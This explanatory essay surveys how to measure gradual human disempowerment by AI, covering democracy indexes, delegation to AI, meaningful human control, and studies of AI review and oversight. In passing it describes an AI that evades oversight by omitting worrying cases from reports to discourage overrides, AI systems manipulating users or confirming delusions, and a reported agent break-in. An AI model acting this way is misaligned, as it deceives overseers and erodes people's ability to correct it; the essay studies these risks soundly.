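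Adoption figures are still useful, mainly when they are low. The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on AI replacing people across most of the economy and the state. If almost no ministry or firm used AI for important decisions in 2035, that would be strong evidence that the process had not gone far. High adoption would be much weaker evidence of disempowerment, because we would see it in both good and bad futures.

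### How V-Dem scores democracy

Political scientists already measure democracy every year, although people define it in conflicting ways. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, mentions Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, as a precedent for measuring how AI shifts power. V-Dem publishes separate indexes for different ideas of democracy, including a liberal one and an egalitarian one, without settling what democracy is. Its electoral index is the foundation for the others.

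The electoral index follows the political scientist Robert Dahl, who listed the institutions that a large democracy needs. V-Dem turns them into five components: clean elections, freedom of association, freedom of expression, elected officials, and the share of adults who can vote. Researchers look up facts such as who can vote. For matters of judgement, such as whether officials intimidate the opposition at elections, V-Dem usually asks at least five experts on each country to choose a level on a scale with a written description of each level.

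Experts differ in strictness, so two who agree about what happened in a country might still give it 2 and 3 out of 4. V-Dem therefore also asks experts to rate short descriptions of imaginary countries, and some experts rate several real ones. If one expert rates an imaginary country higher than others do, a statistical model adjusts for that expert's leniency. The model also gives less weight to experts whose ratings fit poorly with everybody else's. It produces a best estimate for each country and year, with a range that widens when experts disagree or are few.

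V-Dem then combines the five components, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

index = ½ × (E/4 + A/4 + X/4 + O/8 + S/8) + ½ × (E × A × X × O × S)

Here E is clean elections, A is association, X is expression, O is elected officials and S is suffrage. The first half is a weighted average, in which a strong component can make up for a weak one. The second half multiplies all five, so one very weak component brings it close to zero. Suppose one country scores 0.8 on everything, and another scores 1 on everything except clean elections, where it gets 0.2. Both have a weighted average of 0.8, but their products are 0.33 and 0.2, so the first country's index is 0.56 and the second's is 0.5. Giving the two halves equal weight is a compromise between two defensible positions, and V-Dem publishes the components so that readers can combine them differently.

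A disempowerment index could use most of these methods. It could ask experts how likely citizens would be to get a policy reversed within five years if most of them opposed it, and describe each level of the answer scale. It could also ask them to rate hypothetical cases, such as the state funded by AI profits. If the index multiplied its components, rising incomes could not hide the complete loss of the vote. Publishing a range would keep newspapers from reporting a drop of 0.01 as news.

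V-Dem's existing scores wouldn't detect disempowerment in the state that lives on AI profits. That state could keep clean elections and a free press, and so a score near 1, for years after its government stopped needing its citizens. A disempowerment index would need to measure what a government or a company loses by ignoring people. Since V-Dem scores each country separately, the index would also have to account for influence that leaves the country, for example when a foreign company runs the AI that a small state depends on.

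The statistical model used in expert coding adjusts for experts who are stricter than their colleagues, but not for an error they all share. If every expert had read the same paper and expected decline, they might all report decline, and the published range would be narrow but wrong.

Not everyone accepts this approach, even for democracy. The Human Rights Foundation's *Tracking Tyranny in an Age of Democratic Backsliding* (February 2026) announced the foundation's Tyranny Tracker, which sorts regimes into types, and contrasted it with indexes that combine many indicators into numbers. The foundation is particularly concerned with governments that pack courts and harass opponents while keeping up the appearance of democracy. A classification is easier to explain to the public, but it shows no change until a country moves from one type to another, which makes it less useful for following a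 gradual loss.

### Indexes that already exist

In 2025 Kim and colleagues found no aggregate index designed to track how AI changes the distribution of power, so they proposed one. They follow a handbook from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that lists ten steps for building an index, including choosing data, filling gaps, weighting the indicators, and testing how much the result depends on such choices. Their paper mainly covers the first step, the theory, and has no scores yet. For the remaining steps, they recommend several rounds of anonymous questionnaires in which experts see each other's answers and revise their own.

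They also say that researchers measuring power commonly start from an incomplete idea of it, reduce it to a single number, or treat resources such as money as power. Labour's share of output is open to the last two criticisms. But their own index would cover only power that one group actually exercises over another. It might miss a government that could now safely ignore its citizens but hadn't yet done so, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues most want to catch early.

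*AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, by Snell, Mohamed and colleagues, presents CORDA, a pilot index that scores 27 countries on how exposed they are to AI-assisted moves towards authoritarian rule. It uses 29 indicators about AI and 88 about the health of democracy, grouped under economic inequality, the information environment, divisions within the elite, state capacity and polarisation. Scores run from 86.2 for Denmark to 28.6 for China, and liberal democracies take the first ten places. Three-quarters of the indicators measure things other than AI, so the ranking is about what an ordinary democracy index would give.

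The results mostly held when the team changed how it filled gaps and weighted indicators, but not when it changed how it combined the five groups. New Zealand ranks tenth with a simple average and 19th with a geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five scores. Uneven scores lower the geometric mean, and New Zealand's score for polarisation is relatively weak. For example, a country with four scores of 90 and one of 30 averages 78, ahead of a country with 76 on everything, but its geometric mean is only about 72, which puts it behind. The team uses the simple average and states that this assumes strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

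CORDA is about countries' vulnerability, so it is more a forecast than a measurement of lost influence. It acknowledges that its framework concentrates on political actors who use AI deliberately, while gradual disempowerment could damage a democracy without anyone intending it.

The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) rates 135 countries' policies on matters such as human oversight and labour protection. According to its methodology paper, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), the index records whether such measures exist but does not assess how AI affects democratic governance. A country that uses AI in seriously abusive ways can still score fairly well. *Tracking AI Influence* is a public dashboard of economic, cultural and social metrics built specifically for gradual disempowerment. By its own description, it collects signs of AI's influence. The adoption objection therefore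 applies to it too, because people's influence need not shrink as AI's grows.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) comes closest to a single number, with a scale for effective human agency that runs from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). It calls the scale a conceptual shorthand, and notes that any score depends on judgements about which forms of influence matter and doesn't show how people share that influence. A society where everyone has some say and one where half the people have all of it could both score 0.5.

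### Signals that outsiders can collect

Governments and companies control much of the data behind these indicators. Bollinger and colleagues studied how outsiders could detect a loss of control. They list 12 kinds of trace and rate each on how easy it would be to collect and how much it would reveal. They rate two high on both: conversations that users publish in which an AI system manipulates them or refuses to comply, and output that goes far beyond what the task required.

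The trace closest to gradual disempowerment consists of procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings that show an institution drifting away from what its managers intended. These records are rated as easy to collect and of medium value. A journalist could find, for example, that over five years a city had tripled its spending on software that assesses benefit claims and halved its budget for caseworkers. That could mean that the software now makes most decisions, that fewer people are claiming, or that the city has moved its caseworkers to a contractor. The journalist could use the records to decide what to ask the city, but somebody would still have to visit the office to find out which explanation was right.

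The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has documented hundreds of incidents from published conversations. This count will rise as more people use AI and as newspapers encourage them to share what happened, even if the systems behave no worse. Dividing by the total number of conversations would correct for part of this, but only the AI companies know that total.

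Bollinger and colleagues present open sources as a complement to private data and accept that such sources can't detect a loss of control in real time. They also write that nobody has tested their methods on a real loss of control, because nobody had confirmed one when they published in June 2026. The Hugging Face break-in the following month counts as one, at least under the broader definitions, and could be used to test their methods for detecting misbehaving agents. It wouldn't test their use of budgets to detect institutional drift.

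They expect outside observation to become harder. An agent that runs in the cloud leaves traces with the companies that host it, while one that runs entirely on an organisation's own machines leaves far fewer for outsiders to find. For now, advanced agents mostly have to send their requests to a small number of cloud providers, so those providers could report how much AI work a ministry or bank buys. That would still measure adoption, but much better than a survey can.

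## The case that no single measure is possible

Better data wouldn't satisfy everyone. Some sceptics doubt that people ever had any control to measure. Others accept that they did, but think any single number for it would be a moral opinion presented as a measurement.

### Whether people ever had control

Edward Lee, an engineer, argues in *Are We Losing Control?* (2021) that people can't lose control of technology because they never controlled it. He rejects what he calls digital creationism, the belief that every technology results from deliberate human decisions, and thinks that technology evolves. Engineers introduce variations, much as mutations do in living things, and which ones survive depends largely on the culture they arrive in. He borrows the French philosopher Alain's example of fishing boats in Brittany, where builders copy only the boats that come back, so over time the sea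 selects the design. Lee suggests that teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its software engineers did.

Some sociologists go further, drawing on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. *Mind the Gap!* (2023) summarises his theory that society has no unifying point of control and nobody can directly plan how it develops. The University of Cambridge's *Don’t worry about Generative AI. It’s just part of our cyborg-like future* gives the law as an example, since it sorts actions into legal and illegal without considering how people feel about a ruling. Chin and colleagues discuss a 2025 work in this tradition by Steven Watson and Erik Brezovec, who argue that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system, not command it. They recommend "attunement", or learning how a system operates and intervening in ways that suit it.

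But Lee ends his essay by saying that "even a supertanker can be redirected by gentle nudging". His later chapter, Lee (2024), *Are We In Control?*, asks to what extent people control technology, which makes control a matter of degree. The Cambridge article likewise says that public outrage may change what counts as legal. Chin and colleagues reply to Watson and Brezovec that observing a system and shaping its conditions is very close to what they themselves call control. They argue that if we drop the word "control", we can no longer distinguish people who can steer a system towards their goals from people who can't.

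Suppose a health ministry runs a similar anti-smoking campaign in randomly chosen towns every ten years. The first campaign cuts smoking by six percentage points relative to the other towns, and the fourth cuts it by one. The ministry never controlled smoking in Lee's sense, but it steered smoking better at the start. The campaigns aren't perfectly comparable, because the people who still smoke thirty years later may be the most addicted. Lee makes a similar point when he compares steering technology to driving on roads that change with every turn. An auditor would therefore need to compare several kinds of policy.

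A harder problem is that people may affect a system without being able to predict how. A government might ban one kind of advert and find that companies switch to something worse. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that regulators should ask what new dynamics a rule will set in motion, while still treating "meaningful influence" as the aim. An auditor could ask officials to predict whether each policy will raise or lower some figure, then check the answers later. Guessing would be right about half the time. If officials were right 80% of the time in 2026 and 55% in 2036, they would have lost most of their ability to steer, even if their policies had as much effect as before.

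The argument for gradual disempowerment could also hold even if the sceptics are right that nobody steers society. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* accepts that ordinary people already have little sway and that societies often serve them badly. But it points out that even dictators have had to keep their people able to work and fight. AI could remove that limit on rulers even in a society that nobody steers. An auditor could measure the limit without assuming that anyone steers, for example by estimating how long a government could function if most of its people refused to work.

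### Whether humanity can hold control

Lee also asks who "we" are, and calls the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything "patently absurd". One group's loss of control can also be another's gain. Suppose an AI administration replaces a dictator and acts on petitions that the dictator used to burn. The dictator has lost almost all control, ten million citizens have gained some, and no human makes the final decisions. Whether "humans" have lost control depends on whether control means making the final decisions or getting what one asks for. Reporting each group's control separately avoids the contradiction between one group's loss and another's gain.

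This doesn't cover control that people can only have together, such as the power to remove a government. Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party), including Philip Pettit, have thought most about this. They hold that officials dominate citizens, in the sense that Bales takes from Pettit, unless the citizens can control them. Critics such as Thomas Simpson reply that the people, unlike a company, have no procedures for acting as one, so they can control officials only in the sense that they might coordinate. If that possibility isn't enough for control, officials dominate citizens. If it is enough, groups of strangers dominate everybody, since strangers in a restaurant, for example, might coordinate to keep a customer out.

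Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, reply that the mere possibility isn't enough. In their account, a group is able to stop somebody from doing something only if two conditions hold:

1. If the members acted together, the person would give way.
2. If every member wanted this and cared enough about it, they really would act together.

A small game shows how the second condition can fail. Suppose two neighbours can stop a new road if both speak at a hearing. Speaking lowers a neighbour's payoff by 1, and stopping the road raises each neighbour's payoff by 3. If both speak, each gains 2. A neighbour who speaks alone loses 1, and one who stays at home gets 0. Each should therefore speak only if the other will. Both staying at home is stable, and the road gets built if each expects the other to stay at home. This would be true even if stopping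 the road were worth 3,000 to each, because speaking alone achieves nothing.

Ingham and Lovett call a group that meets both conditions a team, and a group that fails the second a mere multitude. In a well-ordered republic, enough citizens form a latent team because they can act together, through elections and other means, and expect others to join in resisting abuses. People under the traditional European monarchies mostly lacked ways to coordinate, so successful revolutions were rare.

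On this account, people can lose collective control in two ways, and an auditor needs evidence about both. First, joint action may stop working, as it does for dockworkers whose port no longer needs them. The record of strikes, protests and elections can show this. Second, people may stop expecting one another to act. A survey could ask whether they would join a protest against an illegal act by the government, and how many of their neighbours they think would join. If 70% would join provided most others did, but nearly everyone believes only 10% would, they are a multitude. AI could weaken people's expectations of one another by filling their feeds with messages that make them feel alone, or strengthen them by helping people organise.

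Ingham and Lovett also suggest a way to recognise domination when the powerful party has never used its power, which is to ask whether people would behave differently if it became common knowledge that it never would. Under traditional family law, for example, a husband could stop his wife from taking a job. Even if she was certain that he never would, employers who weren't certain would not try to recruit her, and she would have less reason to train. Similarly, if a government no longer needed its citizens, journalists might start avoiding certain stories before it had censored anyone. An auditor could look for changes like these.

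Popular control doesn't settle who should have power. Ingham and Lovett point out that it moves discretion from officials to popular majorities, and they leave open when a majority's use of that discretion is itself domination. The idea is also hard to extend to the whole world, because there are no global elections. Governments have sometimes acted together, as when they agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals destroying the ozone layer. An auditor could track whether they can still do this, but that would measure what governments can do, and most people have only a small say in that.

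### Disagreement about which influence matters

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that its scale for human agency rests on value judgements, including whose interests count. It also writes the gap between what AI can do and society's capacity to control it as a subtraction, but says that neither quantity has an agreed scale. Without a common unit, the subtraction can't actually be calculated.

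In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some disagreements of this kind never end because they are about "essentially contested" concepts. People can keep disagreeing about how to apply such a concept, each with good reasons, and no evidence or definition will settle the matter. He imagined a championship that goes to whichever team plays best, with no agreed rule for what playing best means. One team's supporters admire speed and another's admire spin, so each group thinks its own team has won. His real examples included art and democracy.

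Gallie set out several conditions for an essentially contested concept. It describes something people value, it has several parts that people can reasonably rank differently, and new circumstances can change how it applies. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word. All sides also accept the authority of some original example, and competing over the concept helps them sustain or develop what that example achieved. Gallie needed the shared example to distinguish a real dispute about one concept from a confusion in which people are talking about two different things.

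Human influence over society easily meets the first few conditions for being essentially contested. People value it, and it includes votes, wages and culture, which they rank differently. Steven Lukes called power essentially contested for similar reasons. "Gradual disempowerment" fits less well. Ryan Greenblatt complained that people use the phrase in different senses without noticing, so they don't know that there is a dispute. There is also no agreed example, because no society has gone through the whole process and people disagree about whether oil states are relevant. So the dispute about influence probably can't be settled, but some of the dispute about gradual disempowerment is confusion that definitions could clear up.

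An auditor could test how much of the disagreement about disempowerment comes from unclear definitions. Participants would read short descriptions of imaginary societies and rank them by how much influence their members have. They would then agree on definitions and rank the societies again. If the rankings came closer together, the disagreement was partly about words. Any remaining differences would probably reflect values.

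Gallie's argument doesn't rule out measurement. Democracy was one of his examples, and V-Dem measures it with separate indexes for different ideas of democracy. But it is a serious problem for a single total, because the choice of weights can reverse a trend. Suppose a country's scores out of 100 change as follows:

| Influence over | 2026 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 80 | 60 |
| The economy | 60 | 50 |
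| Culture | 50 | 90 |

With equal weights, the average rises from 63 to 67. If politics counts for 60% and the others for 20% each, it falls from 70 to 64. If the economy and culture have equal weights, the average falls whenever politics counts for more than 3/7, or about 43%. Two people could accept every figure in the table and still disagree about whether influence had grown. Scoring culture out of 50 also reverses the result when all three weights are equal, with the average falling from 55 to 52.

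### When more control isn't better

A total score for control suggests that more control is better. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, questioned this assumption in 2022. He noted that self-control is usually good but control over other people, as in slavery, is not. Some forms of control over AI might therefore be bad too, particularly if the systems resembled persons. In 2023 Daniela Vacek replied that people should want considerable but not complete control over AI. She added that controlling other people isn't always wrong, since parents and employers rightly have some control within the limits of their roles.

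More control can be worse even when nobody thinks of the AI as a person. A passenger who can make a self-driving car stop in the middle of a motorway has more control than one who can only ask it to pull over at the next safe place, but is also in more danger.

This is a good objection to maximising a score but not to measuring control. Doctors measure blood pressure even though it can be too high or too low. An auditor can report who controls what and leave others to argue about who should. But the auditor has to separate control over other people from control over one's own life. When a country abolishes a husband's power to stop his wife working, husbands lose control and wives gain it. A total that combined the two might hardly change, although most people would call the reform a clear improvement.

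This difficulty remains if we define control by goals, as Chin and colleagues do. A dictator whose goal is to have everyone obey, and who reliably achieves it, is in control by their definition.

### The line between people and AIs

All the measures so far treat influence that passes from people to AIs as a loss. In an online discussion of the 2025 paper, one reader questioned this. The reader argued that hardly anyone regrets the relative decline of the English aristocracy, because many aristocrats stayed comfortable and most other people became better off. AIs could likewise gain power through peaceful trade without making people poorer, and if AIs had interests that mattered morally, their gains would count too. The reader found the boundary between beings that can feel and those that can't much more plausible than the one between humans and machines, and compared AIs to children who grow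 up and pursue their own goals.

Another reader asked what people would have to trade if machines did almost everything better. The first reader answered that people could live on income from land and businesses, as retired people live on savings, and that the law could protect them. This reader argued that every individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, but most don't live in fear of it. The second doubted that such laws could bind much more capable AIs, since chimpanzees couldn't have used a legal system to keep humans out of their forests. The second also thought AIs might invest better than people and eventually own nearly everything.

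The size of the loss is a separate question from where to draw the moral boundary. A historian can measure how much land and how many seats in Parliament the aristocracy lost without wishing they had kept them. But the boundary affects what an auditor counts. If some AIs counted as members of society, a measure of all members' influence might show no loss while human influence collapsed. The auditor can avoid this by reporting the influence of people and AIs separately, and readers who care about both can add them up.

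People who would welcome a world shared with AIs also have a reason to want the column for human influence. Their argument depends on the transfer of power being peaceful and lawful, and that column should track, among other things, whether people can still enforce the law that protects their property.

### Publishing a profile

The natural fallback is to publish several measures, state the value choices behind each one and leave out the total. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does something like this when it describes a possible future by biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency. These needn't share a scale, and it doesn't add them up. A profile for gradual disempowerment in a hypothetical country might look like this:

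| Measure | 2026 | 2036 | Value choice to declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large strikes and protests that won a concession | 30% | 12% | Organised pressure counts, whatever its aim |
| Adults who expect most neighbours to join a protest against an illegal act by the government | 45% | 40% | Confidence in other people is part of collective control |
| Share of income that goes to the poorer half of households | 20% | 23% | The poorer half matters more than the average |
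| Wrongful benefit refusals that a person corrects within a month | 80% | 90% | Correcting a decision counts, even if AI made it |
| Policies whose effects officials predicted correctly | 75% | 60% | The government's control counts as well as citizens' |

Readers who care most about collective power would conclude that people had lost influence, but those who care most about fair treatment might conclude that they had gained some. Both can see from the profile which figures they are relying on.

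Without a total, however, we can say that influence has fallen overall only if no measure has risen and at least one has fallen. If each measure were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, five measures would all move in the same direction one time in 16, and ten measures one time in 512. A profile with many measures would therefore rarely show whether influence had risen or fallen overall.

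This is less of a problem for gradual disempowerment than for most mixed changes if Kulveit and colleagues are right that losses in one domain worsen losses in the others. Most of the measures should then eventually fall together, and a profile would show the decline without any weights. Recessions can also lower several measures at once, so the auditor would have to check whether the measures recovered.

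A profile also makes it harder to set a trigger for action. Suppose a parliament promises to restrict AI if people lose too much influence. It could act when any one measure falls by a third, but this rule gives a drop in successful protests the same importance as an equal drop in poor households' share of income. Any rule that turns five figures into one decision contains a value judgment, even if nobody publishes a combined score. Choosing which measures to include is also a value judgment. The hypothetical profile omits culture, which gives culture a weight of zero.

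If the figures were reported separately, politicians could quote only the ones that suit them. In this example, ministers would cite incomes and benefit appeals, and the opposition would cite strikes. A single total would make this harder, but whoever chose the weights could bias the result, and this would be less visible.

The auditor can provide part of what a total would by publishing the weights at which the conclusion changes. For the table of politics, the economy and culture, the auditor could report that influence has fallen if politics gets more than 43% of the weight and the other two split the rest equally. Readers then only have to decide whether politics should get more than 43%, which is much easier than choosing exact weights. This method can show the direction of change, but not whether people have lost a tenth of their influence or half of it.

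## When delegating decisions to AI counts as losing control

A profile of influence needs a rule for decisions that people deliberately hand to AI. Suppose an immigration minister is responsible for three million visa applications a year. Officials decide almost all of them without her reading them, yet hardly anyone would say she has lost control of visas. If her department then gives the work to an AI system, the rule has to settle whether she has lost control. Counting every delegated decision as a loss would imply that anyone who hires an accountant has lost control of their taxes, while counting none would let people hand over everything without the profile showing any loss.

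If a minister keeps control when she delegates decisions to officials but loses it when she delegates them to an AI, the difference could lie in her power to take the decisions back, her ability to judge how well the delegation is going, the alternatives she has, whether outcomes respond to her reasons, or whether she would approve of the arrangement after thinking it over. All of these are plausible, but none is enough by itself.

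### The power to take a decision back

Delegation normally includes the right to take a decision back, so the simplest rule is that the minister keeps control as long as she can return visa decisions to her officials. But this power can become impractical to use, as it did at the hypothetical port that cancelled its yearly drill, or she may never find out that she should use it.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable*, a theoretical preprint, that this could happen even with an AI system whose goal is human welfare. The system would have an incentive to make people less likely to override it before it reached its goal. Hurting them would defeat the goal, but influencing what they object to would not. People could then live well while their authority remained "intact in form and idle in force". In the visa department, the system might omit cases that would worry the minister from the monthly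 report it writes for her. Clark's argument covers only systems that treat their goals as settled, and whether current systems reason like this is an open question. But the minister would know just as little about those cases if they were missing because an honest engineer had designed the report badly.

Taking a decision back also doesn't undo what has already happened. If the AI refuses a student a visa in August and the minister overrules it in October, the student has missed the start of the course. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified about a million actions by AI agents, which are systems that can act through software tools, and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. But nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version, whereas the effects of a refused visa are much harder to undo.

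People can also keep control without always being able to take a decision back. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. He can't take the decision back for an hour or so, but he gets what he planned, and he chose the arrangement, understood it and knew when it would end.

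### Knowledge and alternatives

A patient who can't judge how a surgeon operates on her knee still has some control over her treatment. She can refuse the operation, ask another surgeon, and tell afterwards whether the knee hurts. Similarly, the minister doesn't need to understand how the AI assesses an application to keep some control, if she can judge the results. But some results never reach her. A genuine student who is wrongly refused goes elsewhere, and the department's records show only another refusal. Somebody who answers to the minister has to look for mistakes like this.

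Expertise isn't enough for control either. A caseworker with twenty years' experience who has to approve 400 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has about 67 seconds for each. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses the extreme case of a weapons operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. The operator is present and helps to cause the attack, but has too little information, or too few options, to control it. The paper adds that an operator can also fail to control a system by misunderstanding what it can do.

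Having another way to get the visas decided may keep the minister in control, since without one she would have to accept whatever the AI supplier demanded. But people can also control a machine that nobody could replace. Automatic relays on an electricity grid disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second. No person could do this in time, yet engineers control the relays because they choose, test and change the settings.

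Switching suppliers also won't fix mistakes that they all make. Suppose the minister can switch between three suppliers at a week's notice, but all three trained their systems on the same past decisions, and the systems wrongly refuse the same people. She can threaten to switch to get a lower price, but switching won't correct the refusals.

### Outcomes that respond to reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to explain "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons that governments had adopted without agreeing what it meant. They started from a philosophical view called compatibilism, which holds that people can be responsible for their actions even though those actions have causes. On this view, handing a decision to a machine doesn't automatically end human responsibility for it. They proposed two necessary conditions:

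- **Tracking.** The system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** It must always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person among those who designed and operate the system.

Suppose a war breaks out and the minister decides that students from one country no longer need bank statements. If she changes the rule and the AI starts admitting them, its decisions track her reasons. If it keeps refusing them because most applicants from that country failed in its training data, its decisions don't track her reasons, even though every decision before the war may have been the one she wanted. Requiring tracking therefore means that getting the right outcomes by luck doesn't count as control. The residents of the hypothetical town of Ashby got clean water for thirty years, but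 nothing suggests that the supply would have changed if they had wanted something else.

The tracking condition also requires the system to respond to facts. In 2016 a driver died when his car's automated mode mistook a large white truck for part of the sky. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, have since worked on turning the condition into design requirements for cars that switch between a human driver and an autopilot.

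The department could easily appear to satisfy tracing by having one official sign for each day's decisions. But if he can neither understand the decisions nor change them, he can be blamed for them but does not control them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people legally responsible in such circumstances may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

Tracking leaves open whose reasons matter. If a minister wanted to refuse visas to critics of her party, an AI system that did so would track her reasons very well. She would have kept control, but citizens who expected their government to follow the law would have lost it. The minister's reasons may also come from the AI itself.

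### Approval that the AI produced

One test of whether the minister has kept control is whether she would endorse the arrangement on reflection. If she would, it seems presumptuous to tell her that she has lost control. The test gives the right answer for Odysseus and the knee patient, who would both approve of what they had agreed to, but it can fail when the AI has influenced what the minister values. Suppose the AI has drafted her briefings for five years, always putting figures on speed at the top and wrongful refusals in an appendix. She now believes that speed is what matters, and sincerely endorses a system that delivers it. Lukes's worry about power that shapes what people want applies here, though the AI doesn't need to intend anything.

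Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied disempowerment in ordinary conversations with Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking the economy above nature, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view. The comment could be disempowering even if the person could easily have written it themselves.

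Under this definition, deferring to somebody isn't disempowering in itself. A doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions could mislead the patient, which Sharma and colleagues call the potential for disempowerment. Actual disempowerment occurs only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers to be in their interest.

Transcripts rarely show people's real values, so the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They started with 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and another rated the rest from none to severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale.

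Severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as Claude confirming a user's delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

The team also classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Some conversations contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were much lower than average when users had acted against their values, for instance by sending a message that Claude wrote and then regretting it. This is partly because regret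 was one of the signs the team looked for. Ratings were higher than average when users had adopted false beliefs. Some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most kept their false beliefs.

Approval was a reasonable guide when people could see that something had gone wrong, but a poor one when the conversation had changed the beliefs they would use to judge it. This is a tendency among raters, not a measured effect on all users, because the people who leave ratings aren't typical users and each rating covers a whole conversation.

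Ratings like these can also influence the AI, because developers use human preferences in training. Sharma and colleagues tested one model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. On 360 invented prompts, picking the answers it scored highest neither reduced the share of disempowering answers nor increased it much.

An endorsement can be valid even if other people influenced it, as when someone endorses an idea they learned from a teacher. A reasonable check is whether people still approve after they learn how they came to approve. Someone could show the minister the cases that her briefings omitted and let retired officials argue against the system. If she still approved, her endorsement would count for more, though the briefings might already have changed the standards she uses to judge the new evidence.

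### A combined test

In each example where the minister has lost control, the visa decisions could go badly wrong by her own standards and nothing would correct them. This suggests a test that combines the conditions. If delegated decisions started to go wrong by the standards the delegator held beforehand, would somebody who answers to the delegator probably notice, and would they correct them before the harm became permanent?

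Using the earlier standards is crude, because people can have good reasons for changing their minds. But it forces them to explain the change, which the minister with the skewed briefings would find difficult.

Both officials and AI systems can pass or fail this test. An AI system may be easier for a department to check, because an inspector can rerun an old application with one detail changed, whereas an official would remember the file. But a thousand officials make different mistakes, so an inspector can notice when one of them refuses twice as many people as the others. If one AI system makes the same mistake in three million files, the inspector has no other decision-maker's record to compare it with.

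### How much people hand over

How much work people give to AI doesn't show whether they have lost control. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) introduced Stanford's Human Agency Scale, which grades tasks by how much human involvement they need. At H1 the AI does the whole task, and at H2 it needs minimal human input. H3 is an equal partnership that does better than either side alone. At H4 the AI needs human input to succeed, and at H5 it can't function without continuous human involvement.

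"Future of Work with AI Agents" reports a survey of 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks, conducted between January and May 2025, along with 52 AI experts' assessments of what AI could do. In 45.2% of occupations, the level of human involvement workers most often wanted was H3, an equal partnership with AI. For 46.1% of the tasks, workers on average favoured automation. Their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work, which is also a reason ministers delegate to officials.

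Shao and colleagues stress that higher levels aren't inherently better. A higher level doesn't necessarily mean more control, either. A call-centre worker who reads out whatever the AI writes is at H5 if the system can't make calls without him, even though he decides nothing. A novelist whose software checks her spelling is at H1 for that task, but she has given up nothing she cares about.

The person who delegates a task is also often not the person who loses it. Shao and colleagues matched tasks with start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, and 41% of the matches involved tasks that workers had little desire to automate. An employer who buys such a product may keep full control of the task, while the worker loses it without having delegated anything.

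People who use AI agents regularly hand over more decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default for permission before each action. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action.

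Scholars have the same disagreement about autonomous weapons. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, some think that proper planning before an attack preserves human control, while others insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

The interruptions are encouraging, but they may only replace objections that users would otherwise have made when approving each step. Users most often interrupted, in 32% of cases, to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't show how many mistakes users missed.

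### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

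Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, the team estimated that using AI had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share that undid earlier changes (reverts) also fell slightly. A director who saw only these figures might conclude that supervision was working as well as before.

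But the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handled about 310. The number with a human comment rose from about 39 to 65, so people were doing more careful reviewing than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from about 11 to 99.

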